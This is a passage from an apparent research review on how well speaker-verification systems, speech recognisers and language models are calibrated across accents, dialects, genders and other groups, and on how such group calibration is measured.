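Adding 2 to every score for an accent doesn't change the ranking within that accent, but it moves the different-speaker mean closer to the threshold. The threshold was 2.48 standard deviations above that mean and is now 1.81 above it, so different-speaker pairs pass five times as often. If 5% of pairs match, a pair right on the threshold gets a confidence of 0.5 when the real chance of a match is 12%.

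Genuine customers whose accent shifts scores upward get through more easily, but so do impostors with the same accent. The shift also harms an archive search that covers both accents, because strangers with the higher-scoring accent move up the list. In a related result, Ferrer and colleagues found that better calibration also improved ranking on some test sets that mixed recording conditions.

### Which accents were miscalibrated

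To test this on real voices, Estevez and Ferrer built a dataset called VoxAccent from VoxCeleb, a large collection of YouTube recordings of public figures. They drew 35 speakers at random from each of nine countries: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India. For the countries they classed as non-English-speaking, they listened to each speaker and dropped those who sounded nearly native. They also dropped poor recordings, and they excluded all women because some countries had too few female speakers. That left 159 men, 17 to 19 per country. They cut the recordings into chunks with about 16 seconds of speech and compared the chunks within each accent.

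The study tested twelve systems, which combined two embedding networks, three backends and two ways of training the backend (with and without balancing by nationality). The first backend was the standard statistical model. The second had the same form, but its parts were trained together. The third also adjusted its calibration to the length and other characteristics of each recording.

Without balancing, the standard backend had a much higher Cllr for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents than for American and British ones. Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain this, because German and Canadian speakers were also rare and did about as well as the majority. Estevez and Ferrer suggest that German and Canadian accents share more sounds with American and British English. Australian speakers did well with the older embedding network and badly with the newer one, perhaps because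 the newer network fitted the common accents too closely.

Minimum Cllr depended far less on accent. Its confidence intervals overlapped completely between countries, so the differences in ranking performance may just reflect which speakers were picked. Most of the error was calibration loss, caused by different-speaker scores that were too high.

With the older embedding network and the standard backend, 8.63% of different-speaker pairs with Indian accents scored above the threshold of 2.94, about ten times the rate for American accents. Of the same-speaker pairs with Indian accents, 5.58% scored below it. Using the study's weights, the weighted error rate is 0.95 × 8.63% + 0.05 × 5.58%, or about 8.5%. Rejecting every pair would have given 5%. The system's decisions for Indian speakers were therefore worse than rejecting every pair, even though its scores ranked their voices reasonably well.

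The scores may plausibly go up because the system counts the accent as evidence of identity, though the study doesn't test this. If 2% of the speakers in the training data have an Indian accent, a stranger picked at random from them has a 2% chance of sharing it, so finding it in both recordings multiplies the likelihood ratio by 50. That is correct if the alternative suspect could be anybody. But if the offender clearly has an Indian accent, the realistic alternative is another man with an Indian accent, and the shared accent should count for nothing. A system could therefore be calibrated for random pairs of speakers but badly overconfident for pairs with the same accent, which are the comparisons that worry a court or a bank.

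### Balancing the training data

Estevez and Ferrer then retrained the backends so that each nationality had the same influence. For the standard backend, they gave samples from rare nationalities more weight. For the other two, they filled each training batch with equal numbers from every group. Nationalities with at least 100 speakers got their own group, and all others shared one.

Cllr fell dramatically for most countries, with calibration loss close to zero in most cases, and the majority accents lost nothing. The best results came from the backend that adjusts its calibration to each recording:

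| System (older embedding network) | Accent | Strangers accepted | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backend, unbalanced | Indian | 8.63% | 5.58% |
| Adjusting backend, balanced | Indian | 0.51% | 10.8% |
| Adjusting backend, balanced | American | 0.26% | 7.64% |

The rejections of genuine Indian pairs nearly doubled, as expected when scores that were too high come down. By the study's weighting, the result is still a large improvement, with the average weighted error falling from 8.5 to about 1, though it may not be an improvement for customers who are repeatedly locked out. Balancing was also combined with a new backend, so not all of the improvement is due to balancing.

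When Estevez and Ferrer removed Indian speakers from the balanced training data, performance on Indian accents dropped back to where it had been without balancing, even though the data still included French, Italian and Spanish speakers. So balancing seems to improve calibration for accents that have enough speakers in the training data, but a developer can't assume that it helps with others. Estevez and Ferrer suspect that a much larger variety of accents would help with unfamiliar ones, but they couldn't test that with this dataset.

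Balancing may not work in every part of the system. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried a similar kind of balancing by gender on the embedding network in *Improving Fairness in Speaker Verification via Group-Adapted Fusion Network*, and it made the equal error rate significantly worse.

### How far 159 men can take the argument

Each accent had at least 30,000 different-speaker comparisons, but 18 men form only 153 distinct pairs, so a few who happen to sound alike could account for many of the false acceptances. In *Model-Based Fairness Metric for Speaker Verification* (2023), Jahan, Moro-Velazquez and colleagues criticise Estevez and Ferrer's work on these grounds and for neglecting confounders. They simulated a system that treated two groups of 250 speakers identically. A plain comparison of equal error rates should have found a significant difference about 5% of the time, but it found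 one 13% of the time when individual speakers varied moderately, and 61% when a confounder affected 70% of one group's comparisons and 30% of the other's.

In the balancing experiment, most of the calibration loss disappeared even though the test speakers and recordings stayed the same, so a few men with similar voices are an unlikely explanation. Recording conditions are still a possible one, because Indian public figures on YouTube may share microphones or studios as well as an accent, and balancing by nationality would have corrected for those too.

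The claim about ranking has a different weakness, which is that the pretrained embedding networks' training data included the test speakers, though the backends' did not. Estevez and Ferrer argue that 159 people among more than 7,000 can't matter much, and that the differences between accents should hold anyway. But the overlap might have made these men easier to tell apart than new speakers with the same accents. Shen and colleagues show that ranking can suffer when a group is scarce in the embedding network's training data. When 90% of the training speakers were women, the equal error rate was 3.52% for women and 7.22% for men. With equal numbers, the gap nearly vanished. The combination of good ranking and bad calibration is therefore a finding about these systems and may not hold for every underrepresented group.

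### Later evidence on accent and language

*Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems Across Accent and Gender Groups* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2023) extended the earlier work, which covered only men, to include women and tested two systems. Performance on a calibration-sensitive measure was markedly worse for women and for speakers with non-native accents, and balancing again helped without harming performance for the majority. The same team did this replication using the same source of recordings, and no independent group seems to have repeated the accent result.

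Independent evidence from whole languages shows a pattern similar to the Indian one, with different people getting higher similarity scores when both speak something rare in the training data. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (Reuter and Jessen, 2025) compared recordings of different people using a system trained on VoxCeleb, which is mostly English. The average similarity score for two different women was 0.121 if both spoke English, 0.274 for Spanish, 0.392 for Mandarin and 0.398 for Thai. If scores fall evenly around their average, a cut-off of 0.4 would accept almost half of all pairs of different Thai-speaking women as the same person.

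The match is imperfect, since French is well represented in VoxCeleb yet averaged 0.243, higher than Bulgarian at 0.214. The English recordings also came from a different collection than the others. These are raw similarity scores, so they show the shift that calibration would have to remove, not how miscalibrated a finished system would be.

*Tackling the Score Shift in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification by Exploiting Language Information* (2021) shows that a system can also make the opposite error, underestimating the similarity of two recordings when their languages differ. A bilingual customer who enrolled in one language and calls in the other might therefore be rejected more often. The paper proposes giving the calibration step information about the language.

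Current research could easily miss such problems. Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026) write in *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice* that accent bias is still underexplored in speaker recognition, and they plan a large evaluation with much better accent labels. But the error measures they list, such as the equal error rate, use the best threshold chosen after scoring, so they wouldn't reveal that a group's scores were all 2 too high. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026), for a competition on verification across languages, accepts any similarity score and doesn't require a likelihood ratio.

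### A voice-disorder detector that failed differently

A system that is poorly calibrated for a group may also rank its speakers poorly. *Beyond Global Metrics* (Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a system that estimates the probability that a speaker has a voice disorder, using 1,974 German speakers in six groups by age and gender. The table shows the system's log loss for each group, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, divided by the log loss from always predicting the group's base rate. A value above 1 means the system's probabilities are worse than that base rate.

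| Group | With a disorder | Uncorrected | One correction for all | Correction per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 14–30 | 24% | 3.17 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Women 31–55 | 89% | 3.71 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Women 56+ | 93% | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Men 14–30 | 30% | 2.99 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Men 31–55 | 69% | 1.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Men 56+ | 96% | 2.19 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Pooled | 68% | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

After the same correction is applied to all speakers, the pooled figure of 0.65 looks respectable, but only middle-aged men got probabilities that good. The pooled figure makes the system look better than it is because age alone predicts so much in this dataset. A model given only a person's age group and gender was right 83% of the time, the same as the system that used the voice.

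The system tended to call healthy older people disordered and young people with disorders healthy, and it was overconfident about both. Fitting a separate correction for each group moved the likelihood ratios towards the value that means no evidence. For people over 55, though, the result was still 0.99, so the corrected probabilities, while less overconfident, give a doctor little information beyond the base rate. They also depend on this dataset's base rates, so a clinic where far fewer than 93% of older women have a disorder couldn't use them unadjusted.

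Balanced training had worked well for accents but made no significant difference here, so Estevez and colleagues looked for other causes. Young people's disorders were often mild. When the researchers kept only the more severe cases, missed diagnoses fell almost to zero for young men and by 36% for young women, although the figure for men is unreliable because only nine had a case rated that severe. For older people, the researchers suspected that the system was classifying normal ageing as illness, but a model trained only on older voices did no better, possibly because there were too few of them. The network that supplied the voice features had also been trained on audiobooks, where older voices are extremely rare. If it never learned to represent the relevant differences between older voices, correcting the final score cannot recover them.

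## Are language models more overconfident with some dialects and speakers?

Language models answer questions less accurately in some dialects, but no published study seems to show whether their confidence falls by the same amount. A direct test would ask a model the same questions in a standard variety and in a dialect, check the answers, and record the model's confidence in each one. The studies below each leave out one of these steps. Research on African American English (AAE) compares accuracy but not confidence. A study of Indian English measures calibration but has no standard English version of the task, and a study of tweets compares probabilities for judgements that have no right answer. Other studies measure calibration by gender, by patients' identities and by language, but not by dialect.

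### Lower accuracy in African American English

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 2,850 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles, in both Standard American English and African American English (AAE). The models are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo. A language model rewrote the questions using eleven grammatical features of AAE, and AAE speakers rated samples of the rewritten questions 8 out of 10 for realism on average.

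Every model did worse in AAE in every category. On average, accuracy fell by 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 on the logic puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in social science fell from 85% to 71%.

Some of this could come from rewriting that damaged the questions. To check, the researchers converted the AAE versions back into standard English and found 93.7% equivalence in meaning. If the other 6% of questions had become impossible to answer, GPT-4 Turbo would have got about 25% of them right by guessing, instead of 85%, and its overall accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points instead of the observed 14.

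For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) hired speakers of African American English (AAE), some with a background in computer science, to rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming, rather than converting them by machine. Almost all the models they tested, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, still did worse on the AAE versions.

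The two studies measure accuracy, not confidence. Zhou and colleagues also found that the models' explanations used simpler language when the question was in AAE. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, the explanations scored 5 to 11 points higher (easier), which typically meant a shift from college level to about the last year of high school. The simpler language may be patronising, but it doesn't show whether the models expressed more or less confidence in their answers.

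Accuracy gaps also exist in Arabic. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that they did substantially worse on questions in dialects than in Standard Arabic. Telling a model which dialect a question was in didn't consistently help. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that almost all models were less accurate in a less prestigious Arabic dialect than in a prestigious one, though the difference was often small.

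### Would confidence fall too?

Whether a model becomes overconfident in a dialect depends partly on why it makes more errors. If unfamiliar grammar makes several answers look plausible, the model spreads its probability among them and its confidence falls. But if the model misreads the question, it may confidently answer a different one. For example, it could take "he be working", which means that he is usually working, to mean that he is working now.

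Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when it reads them correctly and 25% when it misreads them, and it misreads 15% of questions in a dialect. Its accuracy in that dialect is about 72%. If misreading has no effect on its confidence, which is still 0.80 on average, the model is overconfident by 8 points. (These numbers are invented.)

A first test wouldn't need much new data. Zhou and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 100 exam questions to see how consistent the models were. Researchers could use the agreement between those answers as a measure of confidence and compare it with accuracy in each dialect.

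### An unexpected result for Indian English

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, predicted that TypeSafe's model Jev would be worse calibrated on Indian English than on other text, and found the opposite. Jev chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text. Social scientists might use it to label millions of posts or documents, then check only the labels with low confidence.

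One of the 18 tasks was to label features of Indian English dialect in 266 items. Before the main test, Ibrahim and Zaki registered a prediction that Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) would be higher on this task than its median on similar tasks, because they expected Jev's training data to contain little dialect text. Jev's ECE was instead lower, at 0.063 compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 92% of the time.

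The small sample probably didn't make Jev's calibration look better than it was, because random variation within bins counts as error and tends to raise ECE. With 266 items in up to 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically score near 0.06, so Jev did about as well as a test of this size could show.

The same study includes 19 chat models, which stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Each had a higher ECE on Indian English than its median ECE across the 15 main tasks. The table shows Jev and four of the chat models.

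| Model | Accuracy on Indian English | ECE on Indian English | Median ECE across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 71% | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 0.272 | 0.066 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.291 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 0.377 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 0.712 | 0.271 |

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median expected calibration error (ECE) of any model, but its ECE on Indian English was four times as high. Llama 4 Maverick was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of probably about 0.94. Jev's result is a counterexample to the idea that calibration always gets worse on dialect text, but it is an exception among the models in this study.

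The task had no standard English version, though, so neither Jev's good result nor the chat models' bad ones can be attributed to dialect. Identifying dialect features is also an unusual task. The most common label seems to cover about 44% of the items, since a tiny model got 44% right while scoring almost nothing on the other labels. Only three of the 19 chat models beat that score, all by small margins. Many of the chat models still did fairly well on a measure that weights every label equally, so they probably used the most common label too rarely. That would produce many confident errors whatever variety of English the texts were in.

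The type of confidence also differs, since Jev's comes from its probabilities and the chat models' was given in their written answers. Jev's calibration varied a great deal between tasks. When judging empathy in conversations, it had a confidence of at least 0.9 for 78% of items, but only 38% of those labels were right. Good calibration on one set of Indian English texts is therefore weak evidence about calibration on other dialects, or even on other questions in Indian English.

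A better test would ask the same question about matching texts in two varieties. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) compares accuracy this way, running two versions of Jev and two other models on 31,280 pairs, each with the same item in Standard Arabic and in a dialect. Since Jev returns a confidence with every answer, researchers could use these pairs to find out whether its confidence falls as much as its accuracy in each dialect.

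### When there is no right answer

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities for the same content in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a paraphrase in standard English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

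The models rated the AAE versions as less articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Most gaps were larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it saw one at a time. For DeepSeek-V3, the average increase was 52%. Kondapally and colleagues then trained a Llama model to give both versions the same scores, but this narrowed the gap on only about half of the traits and widened it on others.

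To look beyond the final scores, they compared how probable each score was for the two versions:

Q = average over tweet pairs of log [ P(score | AAE tweet) / P(score | standard tweet) ]

A Q of 0 means the score was equally likely for both versions. For Llama 3.1, a politeness score of 2 had a Q of 0.62. Since e^0.62 is about 1.9, that low score was typically almost twice as likely for the AAE tweet.

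Kondapally and colleagues interpret such differences as differences in confidence. For example, a model might give both versions the same intelligence rating but be more confident in it for the standard one. Suppose it gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.70 for the standard tweet and 0.45 for the AAE tweet, with most of the AAE tweet's remaining probability on a score of 3. Both tweets get a 4, but a hiring tool that ranks applicants by probability-weighted average score would put the AAE writer lower.

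That is a good reason to examine the probabilities, but it doesn't test calibration, because a tweet has no correct intelligence score and so there is no accuracy to compare with the confidence. The lower confidence also isn't a useful warning, as it would be if the model were more often wrong about AAE. It may reflect the same prejudice as the scores, because some of the probability has moved to a worse rating.

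These findings do show that a model can respond to dialect even when nobody has told it anything about the writer. Kondapally and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for AAE, and a study by Bui and colleagues that found similar prejudice against speakers of German dialects. So dialect may plausibly also affect a model's confidence in factual answers, though none of this work tests that.

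### Calibration by gender

Researchers have measured calibration separately for male and female pronouns. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, gave six open models sentences about people in various occupations and compared the probability of a male pronoun with that of a female one. They then introduced a measure called Gender-ECE. They split the results by the pronoun that the model found more likely, calculated the ECE for each group, and took the average:

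Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE for male pronouns + ECE for female pronouns)

The most extreme result came from Gemma-2-9B on the WinoBias dataset. Its ECE was 0.438 for male pronouns and 0.156 for female pronouns, and its Gender-ECE, the average of the two, was 0.297. A model with an ECE of 0.297 for both would get the same score, so readers need the two separate figures to see how unequal the groups are.

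Those figures don't show a consistent disadvantage for either gender. On another dataset, Winogender, Falcon3-7B had an ECE of 0.079 for male pronouns and 0.273 for female ones. Even the result for Gemma-2-9B is uncertain. Its overall ECE on WinoBias was 0.429, almost the same as the male figure, which suggests that it chose the male pronoun nearly every time. The female figure would then be based on very few sentences.

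Sabir and colleagues count a model as correct when it agrees with annotators about which version of a sentence is more biased. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have probabilities that match the annotators' sense of the stereotype, but it wouldn't necessarily treat men and women fairly. And because the groups are defined by the pronouns the model chose, the results can't show whether it is more overconfident when a woman asks it a question.

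### Patients' identities

The study closest in design to the direct test comes from medicine. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of nine general and biomedical models on 2,364 medical questions, along with versions that mentioned the patient's sexual orientation or religion. Describing a patient as homosexual consistently made the models less accurate, and identity markers also made their confidence less reliable. A clinician-validated case study with open-ended answers found the same kinds of failure, so the multiple-choice format isn't the cause.

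The versions differ only in how they describe the patient, so harder questions can't explain the effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, such as the one for Indian English.

Testoni and Calixto also found that combinations of identities worsened calibration in ways that couldn't be predicted from each identity alone. As a hypothetical example, mentioning only a patient's religion or only their sexual orientation might increase overconfidence by 2 points, while mentioning both increases it by 9. A hospital that checked one characteristic at a time would conclude that the problem was minor and miss the patients it affected most.

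This research concerns people described in a question, who may not be the ones asking it. It also uses explicit labels, whereas dialect is an indirect cue spread throughout the question's wording. A dialect could affect calibration because the model associates it with a group of people, because the model misreads the grammar, or both. If researchers found that a model was more overconfident in AAE, they would need further tests to tell these causes apart, such as keeping the question in standard English and adding only a statement that the user speaks AAE.

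### Spoken questions

Speech-to-speech models take a spoken question and reply aloud, so users may never see a transcript or a confidence score. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) devised a way to test such models for unequal treatment in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They synthesized 120 short texts in 24 voices, covering two genders, three age groups and four accents: General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin. The models answered a comprehension question about each text. The researchers compared accuracy between groups and measured how much a model's response changed when only the voice changed.

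The researchers report that two commercial models showed the same pattern of disparity as the open speech models they examined. Their test of the commercial models uses only the spoken replies, so it measures accuracy, not confidence. Every voice reads the same texts, so harder questions for one group can't explain a gap. But synthetic accents may not be much like real ones. The researchers also replaced recordings in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. This may have removed some of the speech that is hardest for models, so the gaps could be larger for real speakers.

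Accent can also affect how a model judges speech that it has understood. Researchers at the University of Washington found that models could transcribe accented speech correctly and still score it lower. Confidence in the transcript doesn't help detect this, even if it is perfectly calibrated, because it estimates only the chance that the words are right.

Suppose two job applicants give the same answer, word for word, in different accents. An interview tool transcribes both correctly, with a justified confidence of 0.98, but scores one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 8. An employer who reviews only low-confidence transcripts wouldn't check either one, and recalibrating the transcription confidence wouldn't change the scores. To find the problem, the employer would have to compare scores for the same words in different accents, much as Kondapally and colleagues did for dialects in tweets.

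### What whole languages can tell us about dialects

The best measurements of uneven calibration in language models compare whole languages. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) trained five multilingual models, all now outdated, to answer questions in English and then tested them on the same 1,190 questions in twelve languages. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073 in English and about 0.18 in the other languages. It tended to be higher for languages less like English or rarer in the training data.

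If the models were overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of their mean confidence:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 51% | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Vietnamese | 44% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 37% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Thai | 36% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

On this reading, the models' confidence fell in the languages they handled worse, but only by about half as much as their accuracy. From English to Arabic, for example, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by about 17. Users would get a partial warning from this drop, much like the lower confidence that Amazon's researchers found for a group its voice assistant served badly.

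More recent models also show a gap. Terranova and colleagues asked 1,000 questions in each of seven languages, using professional translations and avoiding questions that required local knowledge. The models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Calibration still varied with language after they controlled for accuracy, so differences in error rates didn't fully explain the gap. Two newer models tested in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) were overconfident in both languages and needed a larger correction in Arabic, although the Arabic and English questions were different.

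The size of the language gap in Terranova and colleagues' results depended on which type of confidence they used. So did the effect of instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests. Tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. It made token probability and agreement between answers generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but worse calibrated. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this training can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

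A study that uses only token probability or only stated confidence could easily miss a difference between dialects or exaggerate it. When a model writes a free-form answer, token probability partly reflects how fluent the text is. If the model replies in standard English whatever dialect the question is in, the wording of its replies may be equally predictable across dialects. Its token probabilities could then be nearly the same even if it misunderstood many more of the dialect questions. When models stated their confidence, they tended to give multiples of five, so a fall of 2 or 3 points might not show up in any single answer.

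Some of the reasons to expect worse calibration in other languages also apply to dialects. A dialect may be rare in the training data, especially if people seldom write it. But African American English (AAE) shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with standard English, so a model can transfer much more of what it has learned between them than between English and Thai. The differences in accuracy and calibration should therefore be smaller.

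The similarity could also make some errors harder to detect. A model is very unlikely to mistake a Thai sentence for English, but it may read an AAE sentence as standard English with a word missing and assign high confidence to the wrong meaning, as in the example of "he be working". The calibration gap for a dialect could therefore be large relative to its accuracy gap, even if both gaps are smaller than for a foreign language, but nobody seems to have tested this.

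Results for whole languages may also be a better guide to the Chinese "dialects" that are not mutually intelligible than to AAE. The languages in these studies are widely written, with a lot of text available for training. A model might do worse in a dialect that people rarely write down than in any of the languages that Terranova and colleagues tested.

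## How is calibration measured for each group?

To measure calibration by group, researchers sort a model's outputs by speaker group, decide which outputs are right, and compare accuracy with confidence in each group. The arithmetic is easy, but transcription habits, small samples and a few unusual speakers can each create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

### Choosing the groups and the unit

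Researchers first need to know who belongs to which group. For the Fair-Speech dataset, Veliche, Huang and colleagues asked 593 paid speakers for their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language (*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, 2024). Without such answers, researchers have to infer each speaker's group, as Dheram and colleagues did from ZIP codes. Inference puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

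Broad labels can also hide differences within a group. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, tested recognisers on 22 Indian languages. In the state of Karnataka, the most accurate one had a word error rate (WER) of 18% in one southern district and 55% in a northern one, so a single figure for Kannada, the state's main language, would mislead people in both. However, the dataset has only about ten Kannada speakers per district, so some of the gap may reflect differences between individual speakers.

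Researchers can also group utterances by dialect feature. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) did this with 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers of African American English. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening a final consonant cluster mostly affected recognition of the word containing it. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of these features didn't consistently shrink. The study measured only errors, but grouping confidence scores the same way would show whether overconfidence is concentrated in sentences with dialect grammar.

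Calibration should be measured on the unit for which the score is used, such as single words for an editor checking them or whole commands for a voice assistant. Good calibration for words doesn't guarantee good calibration for commands. If each of ten words has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%.

For language models, calibration is usually measured on whole answers, and two answers with different wording can both be right. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use a language model to group sampled answers by meaning, then mark each meaning right or wrong. They also show that agreement between samples overstates confidence when the same samples are used both to select the answer and to score it. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. In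 ten samples, the more common one appears 6.2 times on average, so its confidence comes out at 0.62 instead of 0.50. Choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its frequency in another avoids this. If a model's answers vary more in a dialect, using the same samples for both steps would exaggerate its overconfidence there.

### Aligning speech with a reference

For speech, software lines up the recogniser's words with those in the reference transcript. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes the three possible errors: a substitution is a pair of words that don't match, an insertion is a word that appears only in the recogniser's output, and a deletion is a word that appears only in the reference. Substituted and inserted words have confidence scores and count as wrong, but a deleted word has no score to put in a bin.

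*Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence...* (2021) points out that a transcript's average word score only estimates what share of the words in it are right, and takes no account of words that the recogniser left out. For example, a recogniser might turn "she has never missed a payment" into "she has missed a payment". All five words in the output are right and each could deserve a confidence of 0.99, so the average could also be 0.99 despite the missing "never".

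This omission probably affects some groups more than others, because deletions are common when speech differs greatly from the training data. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018) note this pattern in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, and they trained a network to estimate confidence for deleted words as well. Simpler options are to measure calibration on whole utterances, which count as wrong if any word is missing, or to report each group's deletion rate beside its calibration.

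### When the reference is wrong

Calibration figures depend on accurate reference transcripts, and even professionals can transcribe dialects poorly. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2026) tested court reporters whose certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy in *Testifying While Black*, a study that first appeared in 2019. According to Vice, 27 court reporters transcribed 83 sentences of everyday AAE and averaged 82.9% accuracy. If transcripts like these were the reference, a perfect recogniser would seem to get about a sixth of its words wrong.

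Transcribers also disagree about what to write when they hear the same thing. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE. Any two differed by a WER of 10% to 20%, and a recogniser's WER could change by 5% depending on which transcript was the reference. Most of the differences the researchers could classify involved fillers, false starts and repetitions, and AAE grammar was the next most common category. The transcription company Rev told its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber could reasonably take that to mean writing "he's working" when the speaker said "he working".

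Such corrections distort calibration just as misheard words do. Suppose a recogniser gives 1,000 words a confidence of 0.95 and gets 950 of them right. If grammar corrections in the reference change 40 of those 950 words, measured accuracy falls to 91%, and the recogniser appears overconfident by 4 points, but only for dialect speakers. But if a recogniser trained on corrected transcripts writes "he's working", its error matches the reference and counts as correct.

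Standard references cause similar problems in other languages. Dialect speakers in southeastern Germany put an article before people's names, unlike in Standard German. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) examined the words in Whisper's output affected by this difference and found that 77% didn't match the Standard German reference but were still valid. These were only about 3% of all words, so the effect on the total was modest. The effect can be much larger. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a WER of 25.6%, which falls to 13.8% when the scoring doesn't count differences of convention as errors.

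Sometimes two reference transcripts are equally legitimate. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers on stuttered speech against both what people said and what they meant to say. The best recogniser on the verbatim transcripts came fifth on the cleaned-up ones. A speech therapist may need the repetitions, while someone dictating an email probably doesn't want them, so researchers should say which kind of transcript they used.

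Even careful reference transcripts contain errors. Veliche and colleagues had several people transcribe Fair-Speech verbatim, and an expert then found an error rate of 1.47% in a random sample of 200 recordings. That is low, but the larger Qwen3 model has a WER of only 2.79% for the dataset's white speakers, so errors in the transcripts could account for a good part of that WER. The 1.47% is an overall figure, and the rate could be higher for some groups.

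*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looks for reference errors by running several independent recognisers and flagging places where they all contradict the transcript. In one dataset, this flagged 1,113 suspected errors in 745 clips. The method takes much less work than rechecking every recording, but it is risky for dialects because recognisers biased towards standard grammar could all contradict a faithful transcript.

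### Accepting more than one transcript

A better approach is to accept any of several valid transcripts. For *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024), McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues collected a verbatim and a lightly edited transcript of 16 hours of American podcasts. OpenAI's recogniser had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim version and 9.6% against the edited one, but 5.5% when the scoring accepted either version wherever the two differed. Dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017) reports that four human transcribers disagreed on about 13% of words, and that accepting all four versions lowered a recogniser's WER from 63.2% to 58.0%.

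McNamara and colleagues also scored only the passages where both transcripts agreed, which lowered the podcast WER to 4.4%. This is a fair way to compare recognisers with different styles, but it is poorly suited to studying dialect. Transcribers may disagree most about dialect grammar, and the scoring would leave those passages out.

Bhogale and colleagues collected spellings from the outputs of several recognisers, and 133 annotators then removed bad ones and added others, leaving 1.5 acceptable variants per word. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) found that scores allowing such variants match human judgements better than ordinary WER does.

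The scoring has to be equally lenient with every group. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested models that transcribe individual speech sounds. When they stopped penalising substitutions between similar sounds, one model's error rate fell from 33% to 10% in Spanish but didn't change in Arabic, Hindi or Tamil. This may be because the list of similar sounds gave priority to English. The scoring change increased the relative gap between widely used and less-resourced languages from 36% to about 101%.

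### Why small groups look worse calibrated

Once each output is marked right or wrong, researchers can draw a reliability diagram for each group, using the same bins for all groups and showing how many outputs are in each bin. They can then calculate each group's signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) and expected calibration error (ECE). Because ECE takes absolute values, it tends to be too high in small samples.

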